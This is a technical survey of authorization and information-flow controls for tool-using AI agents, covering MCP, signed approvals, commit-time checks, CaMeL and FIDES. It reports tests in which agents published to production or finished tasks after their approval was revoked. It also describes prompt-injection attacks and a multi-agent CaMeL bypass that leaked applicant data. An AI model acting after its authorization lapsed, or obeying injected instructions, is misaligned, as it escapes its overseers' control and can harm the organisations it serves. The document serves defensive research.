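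If the manager withdraws an approval but a deputy has independently approved the same payment, the payment may go ahead on the deputy's approval. However, parts of two different justifications can't be combined to authorize a payment. For example, suppose the manager approves paying version 7 of an invoice, the supplier issues version 8, and the deputy approves version 8 but then withdraws. A careless checker that looks separately for a live approval and a claim about the current invoice will find both, because the manager's approval is still live and the claim issued with the deputy's approval is still on file. The check therefore passes even though nobody now approves paying version 8.

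Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and prevents it by requiring each signed claim to specify the justification it belongs to. Machine-checked proofs establish that an accepted action then has a live grant for the current version, if issuers are honest, identifiers are unique and the policy requires such a grant. Pooling appeared only in test cases built for the purpose, and none of the 17 advisories involved it.

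The sink has to check the justification in the same step that makes the effect durable. This is straightforward when one database holds both the approval and the record. When they belong to different services, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact effect. The sink consumes the reservation in the same step as the write. However, if the manager revokes the approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires, or slightly later if the services' clocks disagree. The sink must also support reservations, and a plant can't simply require its bank to do so.

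Santos-Grueiro compared this with weaker checks in 300 runs, using separate services for approvals and support tickets. Checking the ticket's version let through every change whose approval had been withdrawn, because the ticket itself hadn't changed. Rereading the approval before the write caught earlier withdrawals but missed those made just after the reread. Reservations blocked the change in both cases, but still allowed a change when a fresh alternative approval existed. CommitGate, the program that selects the justification, added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step.

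### Can the agent notice for itself?

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents stop on their own when an approval lapses, using five models and 18 tasks, each with two kinds of change to the approval or to a fact behind it. Under the instructions, the agent could act only while the approval and its conditions held. The table shows the runs in which the agent completed the task without authorization, on a path with no protective check.

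| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface rejected some requests. The three stronger models followed the rule almost perfectly when they received a notice. Only GPT-5.6 Sol reliably checked for a notice, querying the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs.

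Even a very careful model can't stop an invalid write if it gets no turn between requesting the write and its execution. LangChain's approval step shows the model the current state when the model requests a write, accepts human approval later, and then executes the write. In a paired test, an owner changed the record after the request but before execution. LangChain applied all 28 writes without valid authority, while an adapter with the commit-time check refused all 28.

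Refusal didn't always end the task. In some coding jobs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production. With only a version check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published anyway in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests. With the approval check, none of them published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a separately approved staging area instead, as instructed.

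The protected paths score zero unauthorized effects partly because the sink and the scoring program apply the same rule. The tasks were synthetic, and Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies. The results support the claim that agents need an outside check more strongly than the claim that this check would catch every unauthorized effect in a real company.

Binding permission too tightly can also block actions that should be allowed. In one LangChain case, all five models grouped two approved changes to the same ticket into one message. The first change raised the ticket from version 7 to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. The protected path refused the second change, although a person who had approved both would presumably have wanted both. When 16 workers tried to change one shared record at once, one succeeded and the version check stopped the other 15. In a different test,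 nine harmless actions were refused because of service-wide version counters. The sink accepted them once the claims covered only facts relevant to each action.

### Choosing what must stay the same

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, addresses this problem directly. The mechanism, BSC-R, reduces the security state to a "projection", a list of the facts whose change should cancel an authorization. When the decision point approves an action, it issues a witness:

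$$\tau = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\mathrm{canon}(a) \,\|\, \mathrm{canon}(\pi(z_q)) \,\|\, n)$$

Here a is the action, $z_q$ is the security state at approval, π selects the facts that matter (it is unrelated to EBL-Core's derivation), and n is a single-use number. MAC is a keyed checksum that nobody can forge without the secret key k. At commit, the sink rebuilds the action and the facts selected by π from current data, verifies the witness, and uses up n together with the effect. It also checks conditions such as revocation directly.

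The final version of the projection covers who is acting, for whom, with what delegated authority and under which policy. It leaves out the authorization object's internal identifier. An earlier version included it and rejected valid actions whenever the software regenerated an equivalent object with a new identifier.

To test the mechanism, Shu took 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo and used a separate program to change the state between approval and commit. This left 5,899 actions valid and made 4,403 invalid. Checking only at approval let through all 4,403 invalid actions, binding only the action let through 2,665, and binding only the authorization state let through 1,719. Binding both stopped every invalid action, and all four methods allowed every valid one. Shu had discarded a first version of this test as circular, but the replacement still uses synthetic changes to facts that BSC-R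 tracks, so it mainly confirms that action and state both need binding.

On 2,847 AgentDojo episodes with planted attacks, agents behaved exactly the same with the boundary as without it. In both cases, they completed 80.6% of the users' tasks, and 1.6% of the attacks succeeded. Shu reasonably presents this as proof that the boundary does no harm to useful work, but it also means the boundary prevented none of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. If an attacker persuades the agent to propose a bad payment and the decision point approves it, the witness protects that payment like any other. A more restrictive control cut the attack success rate to 0.1%, but agents completed only 69.4% of the tasks.

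The other result comes from an attack suite that CONTINUITY's developers built to test their system, which carries security information between components. BSC-R let invalid effects through in 25% of the suite's 2,560 attacks, and CONTINUITY let none through. BSC-R's failures were concentrated in areas that its projection omits, including data provenance. Shu also reports a 44.5% rate for a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's approach. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and sink and that the suite tests additional properties, so that figure is weak evidence against the original.

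The same witness would work for a valve command, but only with a projection that includes the technician on the dosing line.

### What the approver sees and signs

A human approval can also go stale or cover the wrong action. AADP partly addresses this by making each approval valid only once and evaluating the action again afterwards. Schrock's EMILIA draft goes further by requiring the approver to sign the exact action with a key that the approval service's operator doesn't hold.

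The approval service computes the action digest and places it in an "authorization context" along with a digest of the policy, the intended recipient of the approval, a fresh random number and an expiry time. The approver's device checks a fingerprint or PIN, then signs a digest of the whole context. In the draft's example, a controller has 15 minutes to approve a $2.4 million wire transfer. If anyone changes the amount or the policy afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

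When several people must approve an action, each signs a context containing the same random value, which is specific to that attempt. Without this value, an attacker could combine one person's signature from Monday with another's from Tuesday and present them as a joint approval. This is the same evidence-pooling problem that occurs with services, and the fix is similar.

A valid set of signatures is only evidence, so the party about to act must still check the current policy and make its own decision. If it can't reach a source it needs, such as the list of revoked keys, the result is "indeterminate", which never counts as a pass.

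The remaining weakness is that no human can read a digest. If the screen shows a payment of 6,000 euros to the supplier but the digest covers a payment of 6,000 euros to a thief, the manager's valid signature approves the theft. Schrock calls this the "gravest risk in this protocol". Two of the 17 advisories describe a simpler form of the problem, in which an approval screen left out some of a command's arguments.

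Schrock requires stronger protection as the stakes rise:

- For every action, the signing software must build the display from the exact data behind the digest, never from a separate description.
- For high-value policies, the display template must be part of the policy, so the signed policy digest covers it too.
- Above a threshold set by the organization, the approver must also see the important details on a second surface that the approval service doesn't control. The bank could send the payee and amount to the manager's phone over its own channel, for example.

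The signed context can optionally include a digest of the displayed text. A verifier with trusted evidence of that text can then detect a display that didn't match the action. The verifier still can't establish that the text reached the screen, since a compromised phone could sign one thing and show another. Only a trusted display would establish that, and the draft leaves trusted displays outside the protocol.

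The agent's own explanation can also mislead the approver. An agent may attach a reason of up to 280 characters, and that text could come from a prompt injection. The signing software must show the reason as plain text, clearly label it as unverified, and keep it separate from the action's details.

Even a correct display doesn't help if the key belongs to the wrong person. An operator who controls the directory of approvers could register its own key under the manager's name. To prevent this, Schrock wants the organization to sign the directory, or a second party to confirm each new key. This protection is specified but not yet implemented, because the reference implementation doesn't enforce the rule that downgrades trust in an operator-signed directory. The check that runs before an action has a single reference verifier and 27 generated test cases in the same repository. Schrock's draft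 is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted.

The test cases can show only that software rejects mismatched data, so managers could still sign without reading. Schrock expects people to approve without looking if requests come too often, and would reserve signatures for rare, high-risk actions. Organizations should watch for approvals that arrive within moments of the request and for approvers who never refuse. They should also run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the screen shows something other than the action being approved.

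## Tool calls

Tool calls suit a general protocol better than any other kind of action because a call already looks like a decision request. It has a name and typed arguments, and the host can hold it until a verdict arrives. There are also too many tools for each to have its own protocol. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

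Those repositories hold tools for MCP, the common way of connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. A program called a server offers tools, and a client inside the host connects to it. The client requests a list of tool definitions, shows them to the model, and sends a separate request for each call the model makes.

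### What MCP authorizes

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, makes authorization optional and defines it only for connections over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment instead of using the authorization flow.

MCP uses OAuth over HTTP. The client must specify which server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for other servers. A malicious parts-database server therefore can't use the token it receives from the plant to spend money at the payment server.

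If a token lacks a scope required for a request, the server refuses the request and lists the required scopes. The client can then request a new token covering both the old scopes and the new ones, so permissions tend to accumulate during a task. An agent that needed write access once to correct a part number may still have it for the next hundred searches.

A server may choose the required scope based on the arguments, so a query about prices could require an extra scope. This is the closest the flow comes to per-action authorization, but the resulting token is still a standing permission, and no message in the flow covers a remaining budget or a person's approval of specific values.

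The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the decision to allow a tool call to the host and the server. According to its *Tools* specification (2026), a person should be able to deny calls, and the client should show the user the inputs before sending them. Servers must have "proper access controls", which the specification doesn't define further.

### Connecting, listing and calling

At the plant, a valid token lets the agent connect to the parts server. The tool list then determines which tools the model can choose. Neither the token nor the list authorizes a particular query.

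A server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes allow, but it also has to check each call. Clients can cache the list, for five minutes in the specification's example, so a tool may stay visible after someone withdraws access. Software that has learned the name of a hidden tool can also try to call it. Mellafe Zuvic found that in LlamaIndex, a call to a missing tool returns "not found" to the model and raises no security event, so nobody would be alerted to an agent guessing at tool names.

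The July revision also removed sessions, so each request is now independent of earlier ones. A server that needs to keep track of something between requests, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent software, warns that this identifier is not evidence of permission. If the plant's agent picks up another customer's basket number from a web page, the server has to detect that the basket belongs to someone else.

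### Working through the parts query

The MCP specification includes an example tool called "execute_sql", which takes a region and a database query as text. Suppose the parts server offers this tool and the agent sends:

```sql
SELECT model, flow_rate, contract_price
FROM pumps WHERE replaces = 'DP-200'
```

The query passes the type check because it is text, but so would a command to delete the table. The decision point has to parse the statement to determine what action the agent is requesting. A narrower tool, such as "parts.search" in the earlier AADP message, puts the part and the model number in separate fields that a policy can check directly.

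*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on agents that query company databases, describes a system that separately checks whether the user may access the entity, the area of the business and the fields requested. All three checks happen outside the model and before the query runs. The plant's agent might be allowed to read pump specifications but not contract prices. If a query requested both, the system could reject it entirely, return the permitted columns with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow the request.

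Returning only the permitted columns would be most helpful here, since the agent can choose a pump without its price, but a query without the price column is a different action with a different digest. AADP has no verdict for "permitted with changes", so the decision point would deny the original query and the agent would submit a narrower one. A refusal does little harm in this case because, at worst, a person has to look up the pump.

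If the plant runs the database, it can stop the disclosure any time before the results reach the model. If the supplier runs it, the plant has to act earlier, before the search terms leave the plant. Neither disclosure can be undone because, as Saha notes, a rollback can't recall data that someone has already read.

Queries that are each permitted can together produce a result nobody meant to allow, such as a copy of the whole catalogue. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information according to its task. An AADP budget can limit the number of calls, but it can't distinguish 200 useful lookups from 200 that copy the catalogue. Checking that a call matches the user's request is a separate step, which matters most when data leave the organization.

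### What goes into the canonical action

For the narrower search tool, the canonical action might be:

```json
{
  "server": "plant-registry/parts-db",
  "tool": "parts.search",
  "definition_hash": "sha256:9b1c...",
  "arguments": {
    "part": "dosing pump",
    "replaces": "DP-200",
    "site": "all",
    "limit": 50
  }
}
```

The server has to be included because MCP tool names are unique only within one server. Two servers can both offer "parts.search", and the specification warns against using a server's own name to tell them apart. The plant could instead identify each server by the address for which it obtained the token, or by an entry in its own registry.

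MCP's tool definitions have no version field. Surapani and colleagues recommend binding each tool to an identity, a version, a hash of its schema and the registry it came from, and rechecking the policy when any of these changes. Hashing the description too makes sense, because the model reads it when choosing a tool and an attacker could hide instructions in it. But a hash can't detect new code behind an unchanged definition. Surapani and colleagues cite AgenTRIM, which reconstructs a tool's interface from its code and execution traces. The plant can't easily do that for a supplier's server.

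The arguments must be in the form the server will execute, with defaults filled in. If the agent leaves out "site" and the server therefore acts on all sites, the approval should cover all sites. The decision point should also reject parameters it doesn't recognize, as Saha recommends, because an MCP schema can allow extra ones.

An MCP server can respond to a tool call by requesting more input. The client then repeats the call with the same arguments and puts the new answers in a separate field. If the permit is tied to a digest of only the tool name and arguments, it will still apply when an answer changes the action, for example by selecting a different site. The digest must therefore cover the answers too.

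The July revision also puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can route a call without reading its body. A malicious client could name "parts.search" in the header and a deletion tool in the body. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* therefore calls for a trusted enforcement point to compare the two.

### Several calls at once

A model can request several calls in one turn. For example, the plant's agent might search for the pump, order gaskets and update the stock record. Each call needs its own decision, permit and report, because one may fail after the others have succeeded. If all three shared a single permit, refusing the gasket order would also block the harmless search.

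AADP's reservations keep the separate decisions within a shared budget, but they don't protect against outdated information. If the agent requests a stock reading and a stock update in the same turn, it writes the update request before seeing the reading. The stock system needs to check that the record hasn't changed when it commits the update.

### What the model receives after a refusal

MCP has two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover problems such as an unknown tool, which the model probably can't fix. Tool execution errors cover problems such as a date in the wrong format, and clients should pass these to the model so it can correct the call. Refusing a call because it uses a forbidden column should be a tool execution error, because the agent can drop the column and try again.

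Under the Open Agent Passport (OAP), Uchibeke's specification for checks before tool calls, a check returns a reason code and a plain explanation, such as that the recipient isn't on the allowed list. This is useful to an honest agent, but also to an attacker who is steering one. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, seeing the reasons didn't help the attacking model get past fixed lists. Numerical limits are riskier to reveal. An agent that learns it can't pay more than 500 euros at once may split the payment, and only a running total would stop it. The safest reply gives the type of problem and whether a person can approve an exception, but not the permitted values.

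MCP also treats an outside service's failure as an error that the model may correct and retry. Retrying a parts search is fine. But AADP's ban on blind retries applies after a lost payment confirmation, so the enforcement point should report the outcome to the model as unknown instead of returning an ordinary error.

### Before the Tool Call

Uchibeke's *Before the Tool Call*, from March 2026, describes how OAP makes its decisions. Each agent has a passport, a signed credential listing its capabilities and limits. Each type of action has a policy pack containing its rules. A hook in the agent framework pauses every call and evaluates the following function:

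$$\mathrm{authorize}(T, P, \Pi) \rightarrow (D, L)$$

T is the tool call, P the passport and Π the policy pack. D is the decision, and L is a signed log entry. The function works through these checks in order:

1. It denies the call if the passport isn't active.
2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't include the capability.
3. It denies the call if no policy pack exists for the capability.
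4. It denies the call if nobody has verified the agent's identity to the level the pack requires.
5. It denies the call if any rule finds a violation, such as an amount above the limit.
6. It escalates the call to a person if the passport requires approval, and otherwise allows it.

The rules can only compare numbers and check membership in lists, so evaluation always finishes. They can't read external state. Uchibeke's example passport has a daily cap of 25,000 dollars, but OAP version 1.0 evaluates each call independently, so it can't check the cap unless the caller supplies a running total. A draft of version 1.1 adds totals over a time window. The reference software doesn't implement escalation yet.

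Uchibeke tested OAP with a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. The contest had five tiers, and the paper compares the most permissive with the strictest.

| | Tier 1, permissive policy | Tier 5, strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Policy decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Seven of the Tier 1 successes came before the policy engine was fully connected, which is why there are more successes than decisions. In 202 of the Tier 1 attempts, the model never requested a transfer. When it did request one, the permissive policy nearly always allowed it. Nobody claimed the $5,000 prize for Tier 5.

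The Tier 1 result is good evidence that persuasion works on the model. The Tier 5 result is harder to interpret because Uchibeke describes that policy in two ways. In one passage it has "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would block even a legitimate transfer. In another it permits transfers to listed recipients within a limit. Across all tiers, 1,453 of the 2,419 denials were for a capability missing from the passport, which fits the first description better. If that description is right, the Tier 5 result shows only that nobody could persuade the software to ignore a ban. The results cover only attacks, so they don't show whether the strict agent could still do useful work.

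The contestants chose their own tiers, and the contest covered only banking. Uchibeke founded APort, which runs the contest and develops the software. A decision took a median of 53 milliseconds on APort's servers, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python process.

### Where to put the check

OAP's hook works only if the framework calls it. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point.

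| Location | What it can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Other routes to the tool bypass it |
| Agent runtime | The task and earlier steps | It is tied to one framework |
| Wrapper around the tool | Arguments | It can't detect hidden side effects |
| Tool server or gateway | The object, the operation and the token | It may lack the task and the source of the request |
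| Sandbox or operating system | Files, network and processes | It can't judge the purpose of a call |
| Service behind the tool | The final operation on the resource | It often has only the caller's credential |

A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to get around than a check near the resource. For the parts query, the runtime has the request for a replacement pump, and the database has the rules about price columns. Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks.

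Under AADP, if the runtime and the gateway each request a permit for the same 6,000-euro payment, the decision point reserves the money twice. If they share a request id, the gateway gets a repeated verdict, which it must not act on. One enforcement point should therefore obtain the permit, while the other layers make checks that don't use up any budget.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A tool's name doesn't always show what the tool can do. A shell, which runs text commands on a computer, can list files or erase them. If it can reach the plant's bank credentials, it can also pay a supplier. As Saha points out, an HTTP client can also "reach effects its name does not declare". A rule that allows such a tool by name allows everything the tool's account can do.

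Fetching a web page can leak data, because the address can carry it to whoever runs the site. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo into 44 local reads, 24 tools that write or act externally, and one external read, which fetches web pages. Although that tool is classed as a read, its calls go through the full audit.

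The simplest remedy is to replace a general tool with several narrow ones. Where that isn't practical, the decision point can inspect the arguments of each call, but this works poorly for a shell command that runs a script or downloads more code. Uchibeke cites security guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA that an application can no longer monitor what happens once a command hands control to another process.

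A sandbox can cover this gap by blocking the shell's access to the network and the stored credentials. The agent then has to use the payment connector to pay anyone, and the decision point can check the actual payment. A sandbox can also stop a command from erasing the disk, but if it allows email, it can't check whether a particular message to a supplier is authorized. An agent that operates a computer through its screen can also avoid the payment connector, since it can make the same payment through a web form.

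### Who labels the risk

A policy usually treats a search differently from a deletion, so someone has to label the tools. MCP lets the server's author attach four hints to each tool.

| Hint | Value if omitted | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | False | A write runs without confirmation |
| Destructive | True | A deletion runs without a warning |
| Idempotent | False | A retry repeats the effect |
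| Open-world | True | Text from outsiders gets less scrutiny |

The defaults are cautious, but the Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledges in a March post that many servers omit the hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A dishonest server can also label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. Clients must therefore treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. A sensible policy could still let such a hint make a check stricter, since a false warning only adds an unnecessary confirmation, but never looser.

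Under AADP, the organization assigns the labels in its own policy, which removes the server author's conflict of interest, but people can still make mistakes. In the AgentDojo study, the researchers classified the tools by hand from their descriptions, so an inaccurate description could have misled them too. Local reads in the study skip the main audit checks, so a write misclassified as a local read would also skip them.

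A wrong label in AADP can disable several protections at once. If the plant classifies a tool that changes stock records as "observe", the call needs no permit, draws on no budget and produces no report of its outcome. The opposite mistake, requiring approval for every parts search, is less dangerous but wears out the manager.

A label can also become wrong without any change to the tool. The MCP project gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. If the plant later gives the same agent a tool for messaging outsiders, an attacker could use the two together to steal private mail. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its schema. The plant's decision point could tie each label to the hash of the tool's definition and refuse calls to a changed tool until someone has reviewed it. When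 someone adds a tool, the review should also cover the agent's existing tools.

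## Data export

Even with correct risk labels on its email search and messaging tools, the plant can't tell whether a particular message reveals confidential information. Suppose the agent writes "Please deliver by Friday" to the pump supplier. If the agent took the date from the purchase order, the message is harmless. If the date came from a confidential maintenance report predicting that the backup pump will fail on Saturday, the same message could reveal that the plant is in no position to bargain. The tool, recipient and text are identical in both cases, so the action digest is too.

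To evaluate the message, a decision point needs information about what the agent read beforehand and whether it shaped the text. Approving a payment also depends on earlier events, but the decision point can store their result as a number, the money left in the budget. For a message, the relevant history is how what the agent read influenced what it wrote, and that happens inside a language model. Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with such influence.

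### What a monitor can't learn from one run

The strictest standard is noninterference. As Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain it, commands from users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. At the plant, the supplier would have to receive the same messages whatever the confidential report contained. If T is the set of all runs the system could produce, the condition is:

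$$\forall t \in T\ \ \exists t' \in T:\ \ ev_{Hin}(t') = \varepsilon \ \wedge\ ev_L(t') = ev_L(t)$$

For every run t, there must be a possible run t′ with the same public events but no secret inputs.

Checking the condition requires comparing runs, but a monitor observes only one. Clarkson and Schneider describe one program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and another that always outputs the secret bit. If both output 1, their outputs are identical, although only the second reliably reveals the secret. Likewise, the plant's log shows "Please deliver by Friday" but not what the agent would have written without the report.

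*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) turned this into a general limit. A monitor that watches a run and stops it before a violation can enforce only rules that can be judged for each run by itself. "No payment above 10,000 euros" is such a rule, but noninterference isn't. A monitor that prevents information flow must therefore enforce a stricter rule, which can also stop harmless runs. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids sending any message after reading any file. The plant's agent would leak nothing under that rule, but it could never send the supplier a drawing, because it has to read the drawing first.

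The limit doesn't apply to software that analyzes a program before running it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the ACE system has machine-checked noninterference results that hold within ACE's own model of an agent. It is much harder to predict how a report will influence a sentence that a language model hasn't written yet.

### Labels from reading to release

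Practical systems approximate noninterference by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and presents FIDES, a planner built around it.

When an agent reads a document, the tool that fetches it labels it with who is allowed to read it and whether an untrusted party could have written it. For an email, the tool can guess that the allowed readers are the sender and recipients, though the sender may have shared the contents more widely.

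**Carrying.** Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context. Text based on several documents may go only to people who are allowed to read all of them:

$$R_{message} = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

Suppose plant staff and the supplier may read the drawing, but only plant staff may read the maintenance report. After reading both documents, the agent can write only to plant staff.

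Before the agent sends a message, the policy engine checks the recipients against the label and requires every one to be in $R_{message}$. A separate rule blocks consequential calls if untrusted text could have influenced the agent's choice to make them. The recipient check alone wouldn't stop a prompt injection, but it would limit the damage, because the injected instruction couldn't send the drawing to a competitor.

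Declassification is an explicit, authorized exception that lets restricted data out. For example, the plant manager might let the supplier learn the delivery date even though it came from the restricted report. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one actor, recipient and payload, the source versions, and the policy, and allows it only once. This closely resembles an Execution Grant in EBL-Core, so a general protocol could handle the release, but it would still need another mechanism to label the data.

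The carrying step causes most of the false refusals. If the agent reads the report at nine and writes "Thank you for the quote" to the supplier at ten, the message fails the check even though it has nothing to do with the report. *GIF* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by estimating how strongly each labelled piece of text influenced the output, then using another model to judge whether that influence matters. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also uses a separate model call, which clears the proposed text only if it is unrelated in meaning to the protected records.

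Such judges can recognize a paraphrase, but they are language models too and can make mistakes. *Agent libOS* lets them veto a release or pass it to someone else, but never approve one. That seems the right role, since the delay from a mistaken veto is less serious than a mistaken approval, which can't be reversed.

Labels also miss what an agent reveals through its choices. If it contacts the supplier only when the report predicts a failure, the supplier can infer the prediction from receiving an email, even if the text doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap and aim for "explicit secrecy", which covers direct flows of data. They argue that closing the gap would essentially mean banning outward calls after any confidential read, which is close to Schneider's example.

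### FIDES and its cost

Reading one untrusted email contaminates an agent's whole context, and the checks may then block most of the actions it attempts. FIDES avoids this by storing restricted data in variables. The planner receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a second model that has no tools and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may allow a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit, but many such answers add up, so a careful policy would also limit the total.

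Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
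| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average across the four settings, the basic planner completed about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the checked basic planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The zeros should be read with care because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A real plant would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. The researchers also hid data in variables only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, so the results are better evidence about hijacked agents than about agents that disclose too much by accident.

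### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a restricted Python program. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. According to *SPA* (2026), a CaMeL policy can use these records to restrict data to authorized readers or to require that a tool argument, such as an email address, come from a trusted source.

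If a supplier's web page contains the instruction "send all drawings to this address", the privileged model never reads it. But the page can still corrupt a value the plan uses, and the policies have to detect that.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance when it tested five models on 112 professional tasks that a main agent divided among specialized agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing that output, and stronger models seem to do this better.

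Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the data-flow policies in these runs, so the figures measure only the tasks lost to planning in advance. A plant that also enforced rules about who may read what could complete fewer tasks.

Researchers also found a way around CaMeL's protection in a system of three agents that were all running it. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The main agent treated the summary as untrusted data but pasted it into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The notification agent therefore also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted values between agents in a separate channel with their labels attached. On a multi-agent version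 of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

A general protocol would therefore have to keep labels attached to data wherever the data go, including into an agent's stored notes. AADP's "source" field can't serve this purpose because it isn't allowed to affect the verdict. The labels have to come from tracking software that the model can't write to.

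### Getting unstuck

Under plain label tracking, an agent's permissions only shrink. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) proves that once a label blocks a send, further reading cannot unblock it. Its system lists possible remedies with the refusal. A person or a fixed rule can approve that exact call without changing the label for later calls, or a registered tool can remove the confidential parts.

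The agent can also avoid the problem by reading the report in a disposable branch of the conversation. The branch returns only a value in an agreed format, such as a date, and the software discards the rest. Even a short value like a date keeps the report's restrictions unless the policy explicitly releases it.

APPA also handles tools that read and send in a single call. One tool in its tests fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checks only the agent's current label would approve the call, since the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet. APPA adds the ledger's expected label before the call starts and refuses the call if the recipient isn't cleared.

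Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate workflows that they ran repeatedly with three models. Agents completed 535 of 600 runs, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 35% when the researchers removed the remedies, and to 56.5% when they removed the branches. Attacks still failed in both cases, but agents relied on these features to complete much of their work.

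Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the same workflows and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves, and the policies left out several of the benchmark's rules, including the one about exact recipients. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what a well-configured FIDES could do.

### When the user asked only for a summary

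Reader labels can't show whether anyone wanted the data sent. The supplier is allowed to read the drawing, so the check would pass even if the user had only asked the agent to summarize it.

The main example in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is an agent that has both read and export rights because its organization needs them for different jobs. A user asks it to show the current period's records and summarize any anomalies. A gateway turns the request into a certificate, a short-lived record kept on the server. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action (read and summarize), the records in question, the limits on any effect, and an expiry time. It also contains the caller's identity and a hash of the request.

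The certificate can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them:

$$P_{session}(u) \preceq P_{static}(a)$$

Here u is the request, a is the software integration, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The gateway hides the export tool from the model and refuses the call if the agent makes it anyway. For tools that remain visible, it checks that the arguments stay within the certificate's limits. Only the user's authenticated message can grant authority, so the words "export all records" in an attachment count as data. A request to find duplicates and then delete one gets two certificates, and the gateway issues the one for deletion only after the user has picked a record.

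Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with three open-weight models, which wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe actions as drafts for human review and executed none. Of the 108 ordinary trials, none completed the task without review, 36 produced a draft, and 67 failed because the model's call was malformed.

The certificates may have contributed little to the absence of unsafe executions. The underlying gateway, OpenPort, already turns writes into drafts, and in a separate test with scripted proposals it executed nothing unsafe even without certificates. The experiments didn't include the real models running on OpenPort alone, so they can't isolate the effect of the new layer.

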